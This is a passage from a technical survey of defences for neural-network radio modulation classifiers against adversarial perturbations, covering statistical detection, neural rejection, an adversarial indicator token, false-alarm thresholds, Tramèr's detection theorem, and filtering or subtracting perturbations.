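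The other test uses the entropy of the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ that the network returns,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. In a trial with three modulations, a fully trained network gave nearly all the probability to one class for most clean signals, but spread it much more widely for perturbed signals.

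Neither number settles much about a single window, because clean windows differ among themselves. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller therefore collected the values from many windows and compared whole batches with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov two-sample test. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of values in one batch that are at most $t$, and $F_2(t)$ the same share in the other batch. The test finds the largest gap between the two,

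$$D = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|,$$

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both batches came from the same distribution. A small p-value is therefore evidence that something has changed. Larger batches reveal smaller changes: for a p-value below 0.05, the gap must reach about 0.27 with 50 windows in each batch, but only 0.14 with 200.

The experiment used four modulations from RML2018.01A and a convolutional network that identified 99.9% of clean signals. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cut this to 48%. The table gives p-values for tests comparing attacked batches with clean ones, and for control tests comparing two clean batches.

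| Modulation | PAPR, 50 attacked | PAPR, 50 clean (control) | PAPR, 200 attacked | Entropy, 50 attacked | Entropy, 50 clean (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.67 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.241 | 0.00006 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.36 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.358 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.16 |
| 16QAM | 0.241 | 0.508 | 0.0144 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |

With 50 signals, the PAPR test missed the attack on 16QAM because two clean batches would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. With 200 signals, the p-value fell only to 0.0144. The researchers' explanation is that 1,024 samples, roughly 100 symbols, are too few for a stable PAPR when the modulation has many amplitude levels.

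The BPSK control is also troubling. It compared two unattacked batches but gave a p-value of 0.0044, so a receiver with a 1% threshold would have raised a false alarm. With 200 signals the control's p-value rose to 0.986, which suggests the low value was due to chance, but a couple of controls per modulation are too few to establish how often false alarms occur. The researchers also treat the p-value as the confidence that two batches share a distribution, and rescale it by the control. The unscaled figures are safer to use because a p-value doesn't measure that confidence.

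Entropy separated the batches far better. Values near $10^{-22}$ with 50 signals on each side mean that the clean and attacked entropies hardly overlapped. But the attack was a single FGSM step that did not take either test into account. Such a step often leaves a signal near a boundary between classes, where the probabilities are mixed and entropy is high. An attacker who continues until the network assigns high probability to the wrong label would produce low entropy again. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller warn that a real channel may also shift the entropy of clean signals, an effect they did not test. Attackers could try to evade the PAPR test by shaping the perturbation to resemble noise.

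Both tests can only flag a whole batch, so the operator can't tell from an alarm which windows to distrust. At a million samples a second, a batch of 50 windows of this length lasts 51 milliseconds. An attacker who perturbs five of the 50 windows can widen the gap $D$ by at most 0.1, which on its own is far too little to trigger the test.

A receiver can estimate uncertainty for a single window by running several classifiers and measuring how much they disagree. Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, trained networks of identical design from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. If the probabilities for a class have variance $S^2$ across $B$ networks, the half-width of the confidence interval is $z\sqrt{S^2/B}$, where $z$ sets the confidence level. A wide interval is a reason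 to withhold the label. The ensemble quantified uncertainty better than earlier methods, including on signals perturbed with FGSM. However, the attack formula uses the gradient of one member network. Perturbations often transfer between networks, and if one pushed every member towards the same wrong label, the members would agree and the interval would be narrow.

### Neural rejection

Neural rejection looks for the attack inside the network. Zhang and colleagues, in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, compared clean signals with two altered versions, one containing an adversarial perturbation and the other containing random noise of the same power. They measured the cosine distance between the clean and altered versions after each layer,

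$$1 - \frac{x \cdot \tilde{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\tilde{x}\|},$$

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. The distance grew from layer to layer for the adversarial version, and at the last layer it was much larger than for the noisy one. An alteration that is hard to see in the waveform may therefore stand out in the network's final features.

The defence takes these features, $\xi = f(x)$, from a trained VT-CNN2 and passes them to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares each new example with stored training examples called support vectors. There is one SVM for each modulation, and its score is

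$$S_k(\xi) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma \|\xi - \xi_i\|^2\right) + b,$$

where $\xi_i$ are the support vectors, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the example belongs to class $k$, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The system accepts the highest-scoring class only if its score exceeds a threshold $\Theta$, and otherwise rejects the signal.

If $\xi$ lies far from every support vector, the exponential brings all the terms in the sum close to zero, and each score falls back to its constant, which is typically below the threshold. By contrast, the probabilities of an ordinary output layer always add up to one, so even features unlike anything in the training data can get a confident label.

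Zhang and colleagues tested the system with a defence-aware attack at an SNR of 10 dB. For each wrong class $t$, the attacker takes one step of the permitted length in the direction that lowers $S_y - S_t$, where $y$ is the true class. The attack succeeds only if a wrong class wins with a score above $\Theta$. The following results are for a version of neural rejection that also modifies the network's training. They cover the nine modulations with a clean accuracy of at least 40%. Rejections count as successes for the protected system.

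| Modulation | Unprotected, PNR −10 dB | Protected, PNR −10 dB | Unprotected, PNR 0 dB | Protected, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 64QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| CPFSK | 65.7% | 97.8% | 1.6% | 34.5% |
| GFSK | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
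| AM-DSB | 61.0% | 85.9% | 21.0% | 61.3% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

On a simple average over the nine schemes, protection raised the score from 43% to 74% at a PNR of −10 dB and from 7% to 32% at 0 dB. The phase-shift schemes did much worse than average at 0 dB, where the system mislabelled between 93% and 98% of attacked BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK signals without rejecting them. The threshold also rejects a tenth of the clean signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly.

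Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, tested the same idea against an attacker who doesn't know the signal in advance. They built each universal perturbation from 50 recorded signals at an SNR of 10 dB, using the same iterative method as Gajjar and colleagues, but required each addition to produce a wrong label with a score above the threshold. They repeated this with ten random sets of recordings and tested the resulting perturbations on 5,490 signals. At a PNR of 0 dB, the defence raised accuracy by almost 20%, and by less when the perturbation was weaker.

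Both tests of neural rejection used the one-step gradient method to choose the direction of the perturbation. The gradient of the SVM score contains the same exponential factor as the score, so it shrinks as the features move away from the training data. An attack can therefore fail to find a clear direction even where a successful perturbation exists. PGD takes many steps and is a harder test. When Zhang and colleagues used it in their 2025 transformer study, nearly all attacked signals passed neural rejection with a wrong label at a PNR of 0 dB.

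### The adversarial indicator token

The transformer study proposes a detector that is part of the classifier itself. A transformer divides the received window into short patches and turns each into a vector of numbers, here 128 of them. In every layer it updates each vector with a weighted average of information from all the vectors. The weights, known as attention, are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

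where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ come from the vectors through learned matrices, $d_k$ is their length, and the softmax makes each row of weights add up to one. Transformers for classification usually include an additional vector, the classification token, that belongs to no patch. It gathers information from the patches, and the network reads the modulation from its final state.

Zhang and colleagues add one more vector of this type, the adversarial indicator token. It passes through the same four layers, then two small layers use it to classify the signal as "clean" or "attacked". The classification token can also attend to the indicator, so what the network learns about attacks can influence the label.

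Training starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. For every clean window $x$ with true label $y$, PGD produces a perturbed version $x'$, with larger perturbations at higher SNRs. If $f_c$ is the modulation output and $f_d$ the detection output, the loss is

$$\beta\left[L(f_c(x), y) + L(f_c(x'), y)\right] + (1-\beta)\left[L(f_d(x), \text{clean}) + L(f_d(x'), \text{attacked})\right].$$

The first bracketed term applies adversarial training, which makes the classifier less sensitive to perturbations, and the second trains the detector. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term has nine times the weight of the first.

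The researchers attack both outputs together. They compute

$$g = \nabla_x L(f_c(x), y) + \nabla_x L(f_d(x), \text{attacked})$$

and move the signal along $g$, which makes the true label and the verdict "attacked" less probable. The one-step attack, FGM, does this once. PGD repeats the step until the label is wrong and the alarm is off. Their prose gives the opposite detection label for the iterative attacks, which would push signals towards detection, but their algorithm listings have the right one. Anyone repeating the experiment should follow the listings.

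The next table gives results for RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. A miss is an attacked signal that the system neither flags nor labels correctly. The comparison systems are an ordinary transformer, two systems that use forms of adversarial training, and neural rejection.

| | FGM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked signals flagged, PNR −10 dB | 85% | 80% |
| Attacked signals flagged, PNR 0 dB | 89% | 68% |
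| Miss rate, PNR 0 dB | nearly 0% | 32% |
| Miss rate of the four comparison systems, PNR 0 dB | 58–73% | almost 100% |
| "Accuracy" compared with neural rejection, PNR −10 dB | about 30% higher | 26% higher |
| "Accuracy" compared with an adversarially trained transformer, PNR −10 dB | around 13% higher | about 10% higher |

The study calculates "accuracy" over 1,000 clean signals and 1,000 attacked ones together, counting an attacked signal as correct if the system flags it. The result is therefore neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy. A system that labelled 80% of the clean signals correctly and flagged every attacked one would score 90% without identifying the modulation of any attacked signal.

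The PGD results at 0 dB come close to this. The system flagged 68% of attacked signals and misclassified the other 32% without raising an alarm, so practically none passed with a correct label. For a military listener, a miss rate of 32% is a large improvement on nearly 100%, but a receiver that needs the label gains almost nothing.

The study also doesn't report the false-alarm rate. The pooled accuracy combines false alarms with ordinary misclassifications, so it doesn't show how many errors were false alarms. The comparison with neural rejection would be fairer if both methods had the same false-alarm rate.

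Even the PGD figures may be optimistic. The attack gives the classification and detection gradients equal weight, but an attacker could change the weights or target one output at a time. The researchers also scale every PGD perturbation to exactly the permitted power, so that each result has a definite PNR. A real attacker could use less power, and for some signals a weaker perturbation may be harder to detect. A test of "up to 0 dB" should try several strengths and count the defence as having failed on a signal if any of them works.

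On a second dataset, with a fading channel and both ordinary and impulsive noise, the system missed 13% of PGD attacks in a case where the comparison systems missed almost all of them. The design can therefore work beyond the simplest simulated channel, although the experiment adds the perturbation at the receiver instead of transmitting it.

To explain the method, the researchers examined which parts of attacked signals received high attention weights. An adversarially trained transformer gave an average of 165 input values at least half the maximum weight, while the version with the indicator token gave only 38 that much. They interpret this as a focus on the most useful features. The lower count shows that attention is more concentrated, but not that these values reveal the attack.

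The token adds almost no computing time. On a desktop graphics processor, the transformer took 0.21 seconds to process 1,000 windows with or without it, while neural rejection took 2.43 seconds. At a million samples a second, 1,000 windows of 128 samples arrive in 0.13 seconds, so neither system could check every window of a continuous recording at the measured speed. A station would have to check only some of the windows or use more hardware.

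### Thresholds and false alarms

A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean signals. The usual procedure is to score clean signals not used in training and set the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of them. Neural rejection's 10% was chosen this way, but a station could choose 1% and miss more attacks.

Conformal methods give this procedure a guarantee. Suppose a score measures how strange a signal looks, and $n$ clean calibration signals have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new signal with score $s$ gets the value

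$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{n+1},$$

and the system flags it if $p$ is at most $\alpha$. With 999 calibration signals and $\alpha = 0.01$, this means flagging a signal if no more than nine of them look as strange. The probability of flagging a clean signal is then at most $\alpha$, however good or bad the score. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) used conformal theory in a detector for modulation classifiers called the Conformal Shield, which also assesses how reliable each label is.

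The guarantee holds only while new clean signals come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a new antenna, a busier band or a lower SNR can invalidate it. For example, a threshold calibrated at an SNR of 10 dB would probably flag many weak clean signals. The guarantee also does not limit how many attacks go undetected, because the attacker can choose perturbed signals that look ordinary.

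Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The following numbers are invented to show the effect. A detector flags 90% of attacked windows and 1% of clean ones, and an attacker perturbs one window in 1,000. A million windows then divide as follows:

| | Windows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1,000 | 900 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

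Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8%, are true. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of attacked windows, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 9%. To make half the alarms true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. With a 10% false-alarm rate, as in the neural rejection experiments, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true. At a million samples a second, a receiver classifies about 7,800 windows of 128 samples every second, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 78 false alarms a second.

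No operator could investigate every alarm individually, so a sensible system would look for clusters. It could react only when at least three of ten consecutive windows raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent, about one in 9,000 clean groups would trigger a reaction, while a continuous attack detected in 90% of windows would almost always be caught. But real false alarms can cluster, because an odd channel or an unfamiliar transmitter lasts for many windows and may trigger an alarm in all of them. An attacker can also perturb fewer windows, though this produces fewer wrong labels.

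Published experiments don't show what these rates would be at a working station, because they typically use test sets in which half or all of the signals are attacked and don't measure how often attacks occur in practice. A specification should state how many alarms per hour the operator can handle, and the designer can derive the threshold from that number.

### What a receiver can do after an alarm

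An alarm is useful only if the receiver then does something better than accept the label. The simplest response is to discard the window and wait for the next one. The receiver loses little this way if the signal lasts for many windows and the attack is intermittent. If the attack is continuous, the receiver gets no labels, which may be what the attacker wants. An attacker who cannot get a wrong label past the detector can still disable the classifier by deliberately triggering alarms.

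A receiver can instead switch to a different method for the suspicious window. Zhang and colleagues suggest older modulation classifiers based on higher-order statistics, which are averages of products of several signal samples and differ between modulations. A perturbation computed for the neural network isn't designed to fool these classifiers, though an attacker who expects the switch can design one against both methods. On a cooperative link, the receiver could request the modulation type from the transmitter, which loses the convenience of automatic identification but keeps the link working.

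Other systems try to repair perturbed signals after detecting them. *Adversarial Example Detection and Restoration Defensive Framework for Signal Intelligent Recognition Networks* describes a detector that combines the error of a model trained to reproduce its input with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On RML2016.10a, the detector caught up to 88% of perturbed signals across five attacks. Restoring the perturbed signals before classification improved recognition by more than 40%. Dong and colleagues also repair signals after detection, using estimates of how much each part of the input affected the label.

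A defense can repair a signal without first making a yes-or-no decision about whether it is perturbed. *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, describes a system in which a generative network first produces a new version of the signal to weaken any perturbation. Two classifier branches, one for original signals and one for adversarial signals, then each return an answer, and the system weights the answers by how suspicious the signal looks. A signal near the threshold gets a compromise between the two answers, so a small error in the suspicion score does less harm than it would in a yes-or-no decision. But the score still determines which branch has more influence, so an attacker has a reason to manipulate it.

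### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

The gap in difficulty between detecting an attacked signal and naming its modulation is smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* for any classifier and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the L2 norm.

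Call a detector robust on a clean signal $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every signal within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given a received signal $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, use that label.
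2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all signals within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that signal.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat{x}$, a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different signal $x'$, but $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$ and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector correctly labels every signal it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the answer is right whichever signal the search finds.

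The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects a signal if any other signal within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. It also rejects clean signals near a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

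The search in step 2 is far too slow for practical use, but the theorem provides a good test of plausibility. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for images. One was reported to achieve 75% robust accuracy, with rejections counted as successes, against L2 perturbations of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The main reason for these implausible results was weak testing. Most designers had tried a few fixed attacks and assumed that the detector would stop all others. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

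The constructed classifier may use unlimited computing time, so it can be unrealistically powerful without logical contradiction. Tramèr replies that robust image classifiers seem to be limited by the amount of training data, and that the construction needs no more data than the detector did. Results with mathematical guarantees, which no later attack can overturn, also fit the theorem. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a given perturbation size, and a separately developed detector reached 37% at twice that size.

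For radio, half the L2 distance means a quarter of the power, or 6 dB less. A detector that withstands perturbations up to a PNR of 0 dB therefore implies a slow classifier that withstands them up to −6 dB. The implied classifier's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus the share of clean signals that the system rejects or mislabels and the share of attacks it misses. If we assume that the indicator-token system failed on 20% of clean signals, its 32% miss rate under PGD would imply a classifier with at least 48% robust accuracy at −6 dB. Its near-zero miss rate under FGM would imply about 80%, meaning that the perturbation did no harm. If the implied accuracy is much higher than that of the best adversarially trained classifier at −6 dB, a designer should suspect that the attack was too weak.

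The theorem still allows useful detectors. The 6 dB gain means an attacker needs four times the power to defeat the detector. Fast detection can also exist where fast correction does not. As an extreme example, a digital signature on stored samples exposes any change at once. A receiver with unlimited time could also recover the original by trying every nearby window until the signature matched, but no real receiver could finish that search.

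Tramèr's result also concerns detectors that withstand every perturbation within a given distance. A third party who transmits one universal perturbation over an unknown channel has far fewer options, so a detector could stop this attacker without implying a breakthrough in classification. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of almost 20% against universal perturbations, which is consistent with this, but they added the perturbations directly to the classifier's input instead of passing them through a channel.

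## Filtering out or subtracting the perturbation

Detecting a perturbation lets the receiver withhold a wrong label, but to recover the right one it has to remove the perturbation. It can try this without a detailed model of clean signals, either by filtering out the frequencies where the signal is weak or by estimating a perturbation that repeats and subtracting it. Both methods take little computation, and both work much better against an attacker who does not expect them.

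### Where the signal and the perturbation lie in the spectrum

The discrete Fourier transform splits a window of $N$ samples into $N$ frequency components,

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N}.$$

In a 128-sample window, index 0 is the carrier frequency and index 64 is the frequency farthest from it. Indices 65 to 127 mirror the first half and represent frequencies below the carrier.

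Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, averaged the spectra of RML2016.10a windows at an SNR of 18 dB. The energy of the clean signals was concentrated below index 15, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread over a much wider range. The dataset has eight samples per symbol, so a clean signal changes slowly from one sample to the next and has little energy at high frequencies. The attack formulas do not limit perturbations to low frequencies.

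However, the perturbations are not spread evenly across frequencies. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) treats the 31 frequencies closest to the carrier as the signal's band and measures how much of each perturbation's energy falls outside it. A flat spectrum would put 76% of the energy outside the band, but the lowest share among FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations on RML2016.10a was about 22%. Much of an ordinary perturbation can therefore lie in the signal's band, where a filter cannot remove it without removing the signal too.

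The linear approximation of the loss shows what a filter can achieve. If $R_k$ and $G_k$ are the Fourier components of the perturbation and of the gradient, both written as complex numbers, the rise in the loss is a sum over frequencies:

$$r^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \mathrm{Re}\!\left(R_k^{*}\,G_k\right).$$

A filter with gain $H_k$ replaces $R_k$ with $H_k R_k$, which removes the terms at the blocked frequencies and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

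### A low-pass filter in front of the classifier

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used a Butterworth filter, a standard design with a smooth response and no ripples. The share of power that it passes at index $k$ is

$$|H_k|^2 = \frac{1}{1 + (k/k_c)^{2m}},$$

where $k_c$ is the cut-off and $m$ the order. A higher order gives a sharper cut-off but shifts the waveform more in time, so the researchers chose $m = 2$. With a cut-off at index 20, this filter passes 94% of the power at index 10, half at index 20, 6% at index 40 and less than 1% at index 64.

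To choose the cut-off, they measured the accuracy of the VT-CNN2 classifier under FGSM at a range of cut-offs. When they applied the filter only at test time, accuracy first rose with the cut-off and then fell, because a very low cut-off removes too much of the signal and a high one lets most of the perturbation through. When they also trained the classifier on filtered signals, accuracy was higher and levelled off instead of falling. They chose index 20, where the curve flattened.

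They then added Gaussian noise to the signal, before or after the filter. The complete defence raised accuracy by an average of 19.37 percentage points under FGSM and 18.21 points under PGD. Most of this gain probably comes from the filter, because the paper reports an average gain of about 20 points from training on filtered signals alone. It also reports that noise improved accuracy further, so the averages cannot all cover the same tests, and the contribution of the noise is unclear. The noise is also meant to allow a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations.

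Adversarial training and training with added noise both worked about as intended against weak attacks ($\varepsilon = 0.005$) but lost their effect against stronger ones, where the filter-based defence still helped. The paper does not describe an attack computed through the filter, so the gains show how the defence performs against an attacker who does not account for the filter.

The next table shows how much power the filter removed from the signal and from the perturbation. The last column shows the resulting change in the signal's power relative to the perturbation's.

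| Modulation | Signal lost | Perturbation lost | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.75 dB | 3.83 dB | +2.08 dB |
| CPFSK | 1.01 dB | 2.93 dB | +1.92 dB |
| GFSK | 0.29 dB | 2.13 dB | +1.84 dB |
| QPSK | 1.59 dB | 3.37 dB | +1.78 dB |
| Wideband FM | 0.21 dB | 1.32 dB | +1.11 dB |
| AM-DSB | 0.20 dB | 1.28 dB | +1.08 dB |
| 8PSK | 1.62 dB | 2.59 dB | +0.97 dB |
| 16QAM | 1.62 dB | 2.52 dB | +0.90 dB |
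| 64QAM | 1.63 dB | 2.51 dB | +0.88 dB |
| PAM4 | 1.65 dB | 1.77 dB | +0.12 dB |
| AM-SSB | 9.79 dB | 2.99 dB | −6.80 dB |

For the first ten modulations, the average improvement is only 1.3 dB, the same as if the attacker had shrunk the perturbation by 14%. That seems far too little to explain a gain of nearly 20 points.

Wen and colleagues' filter experiment shows the same mismatch. They used HisarMod2019.1, a simulated dataset with 26 modulations and only two samples per symbol, so their 135 kHz filter passed about two thirds of the 200 kHz of recorded spectrum. The filter weakened FGSM perturbations by just 1.59 dB relative to the signal, yet the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 41%.

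The most likely explanation is that the blocked frequencies contributed far more than their share to the rise in the loss. Zhang, Fu and colleagues argue that networks easily pick up high-frequency components, which an attacker can exploit with little effort. A clean signal contains little but noise at these frequencies, so filtering them out removes little that a classifier needs. Training on filtered signals may also help by making the classifier rely on the frequencies that remain.

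### The failure on AM-SSB

The filter removes about 90% of the power of AM-SSB signals but only half the power of the perturbation, which makes the perturbation almost five times as strong relative to the signal. AM-SSB is an analogue scheme that transmits on only one side of the carrier, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suspect that their filter damages it by treating both sides alike. But symmetry alone would not remove 90% of a signal's power, so most of the energy in these windows must lie above the cut-off.

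Choosing a filter is especially difficult for modulation classification. In an ordinary receiver, the scheme and bandwidth of the wanted signal are known, so the filter can be set to match them. A classifier receives the signal before its modulation is known, so it cannot use a filter suited to the scheme. It could first estimate the occupied bandwidth and adapt the filter, but an attacker might then add energy outside the signal's band to make the receiver widen the filter.

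The margin between signal and perturbation also depends on the sampling rate. At eight samples per symbol, most of the recorded spectrum is empty and the filter can discard it, but at two, as in HisarMod2019.1, there is much less to discard. A defender should therefore not assume that the cut-off of 20 out of 64, or the gains that came with it, will carry over to a receiver with another sampling rate or a wider mix of signals.

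### Homomorphic filtering

Engineers originally used homomorphic filtering to separate components that are multiplied together, such as the lighting and surface detail in a photograph. The method usually takes a logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, then filters the result and reverses the logarithm. In *HFAD*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it to weaken a signal's high-frequency components before classification, and also trained on altered copies of the signals (data augmentation). They report that the classifier stayed accurate and withstood a range of white-box and black-box attacks.

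It is not entirely clear which frequencies the method needs to suppress, because an earlier version, *Homomorphic Filtering Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, describes a filter that weakens the low-frequency components instead. Anyone reproducing the defence would need to settle this first. It is also unclear from the label "white-box" whether the attacks took the filter into account. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise HFAD and similar preprocessing more broadly. They argue that most such methods model the distribution of clean signals only to a limited extent, and they propose a learned denoiser for that reason.

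### Perturbations inside the signal's own band

An attacker who expects a filter can confine the perturbation to the band that the filter has to pass. This means giving up the terms outside that band in the sum over frequencies and putting all the power into the terms inside it.

If the gradient's energy is spread evenly over the 128 frequencies, the 31 frequencies in the band hold 24% of it. A perturbation confined to the band then raises the loss about half as much as an unrestricted one of the same power, so the attacker needs roughly 6 dB more power to make up the difference. The attacker needs more than that if the classifier is mostly sensitive to frequencies outside the band, and less if it is mostly sensitive to those inside.

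In the experiments of Zhang, Fu and colleagues, restricting the perturbation to the signal's band weakened the attack very little. Their in-band attack on RML2016.10a put only 1.7% of the perturbation's energy outside that band. It cut the accuracy of a convolutional network to 15.9% over the whole dataset, compared with 20.4% for PGD and 42.6% for a universal perturbation under the same limit on the change to each value. Guessing among eleven classes would score 9%. The comparison somewhat favors the in-band attack, because it took 100 steps while PGD took ten. With 30 steps, PGD cut accuracy to 17.7%, and above an SNR of 10 dB the two attacks did about equally well. The in-band perturbations also distorted the waveform about half as much as those of FGSM.

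Unlike Zhang, Fu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues put a filter in front of the classifier. Their in-band attack still succeeded on about 90% of signals after filtering, while the success rates of the four ordinary attacks fell by more than half. Relative to the signal, the filter weakened the ordinary perturbations by 1.25 to 1.59 dB and the in-band one by only 0.27 dB. The attacker in this study is the transmitter and so knows the signal's bandwidth. A third party could determine it from the spectrum of earlier transmissions.

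A transmitter can also keep the perturbation within the signal's band without calculating where that band lies. In *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020), the transmitter filters a copy of its signal and adds the result to the signal as the perturbation. A linear filter can strengthen or weaken the frequencies it receives but cannot create new ones. The perturbation therefore has no energy at frequencies where the signal has none, so a low-pass filter at the receiver has no out-of-band perturbation to remove.

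The defender's one remaining advantage is that the in-band attack of Zhang, Fu and colleagues depended heavily on knowing the network. It reduced accuracy to between 5% and 14% on the network it was computed for, but only to between 26% and 41% on four others. This advantage is not dependable, because a version of the attack computed using several networks transferred better than PGD.

A filter is still worth having at the regulator's monitoring station because it requires almost no resources and forces the attacker to work within the band. However, it should not count as evidence that the station is robust. Under the station's specification, the perturbation's power is measured after the filter and the attacker is assumed to know the defence, so the station has to withstand an attack that wastes no power outside the band.

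### Subtracting a perturbation that repeats

When a perturbation is at the same frequency as the signal, a filter cannot separate them, but a receiver that knows the perturbation can subtract it. The universal perturbation of Sadeghi and Larsson, for instance, is the same for every signal. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, showed how a receiver can use this repetition to learn the perturbation and subtract it.

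The method uses pilots, sequences that the transmitter sends and the receiver knows in advance. Radios normally use them to measure the channel. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the $i$-th pilot as it should arrive, $\mathbf{y}_i$ is what the receiver records, and $\mathbf{n}_i$ is the noise, the average difference over $M$ pilots is

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{p}_i) = \boldsymbol{\delta} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{n}_i.$$

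The perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the same every time, so averaging leaves it unchanged, while the noise varies and its power falls by a factor of $M$. If the perturbation is as strong as the noise, the error in an estimate from a single pilot is as strong as the perturbation. With 100 pilots the error is 20 dB weaker than the perturbation, and with the 10,000 that Bahramali and colleagues used it is 40 dB weaker. The receiver then subtracts the estimate $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ from every signal before classifying it.

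They tested this on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, with the convolutional network that O'Shea and colleagues designed for the dataset. When the receiver subtracted its estimate of the fixed perturbation, the attack reduced accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.67.

However, the perturbation must keep the same shape, timing and phase while the receiver collects its pilots. Collecting 10,000 windows of 128 samples takes 1.28 seconds at a million samples a second. Bahramali and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control the perturbation's phase relative to the signal, so the receiver must also work out this phase before subtracting the perturbation. Only a receiver that cooperates with the transmitter has pilots, so a military listener or the monitoring station cannot use this method.

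A receiver without pilots might still average the windows themselves. Data symbols vary from window to window and largely cancel, while a perturbation that repeats every 128 samples adds up. The signal now acts as noise, so the receiver needs more windows for the same precision. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, signal and noise together have eleven times the perturbation's power, and it takes about 1,100 windows, or 0.14 seconds, to bring the error 20 dB below the perturbation. But if the attacker's and receiver's oscillators differ by just 7 Hz, the perturbation rotates through a full turn in that time, so it averages out too. The receiver would have to track and correct this rotation. A steady carrier, as in some forms of AM, would also remain after averaging and distort the estimate.

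### Perturbations that keep changing

An attacker can respond to this defence by varying the perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces a different universal perturbation for each transmission, and tested it against the same kind of defence. Because the defender could no longer estimate one fixed vector, they assumed that the defender knew the generator's design but not its learned parameters, trained a copy on the same data, and subtracted the copy's output from each signal. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.23.

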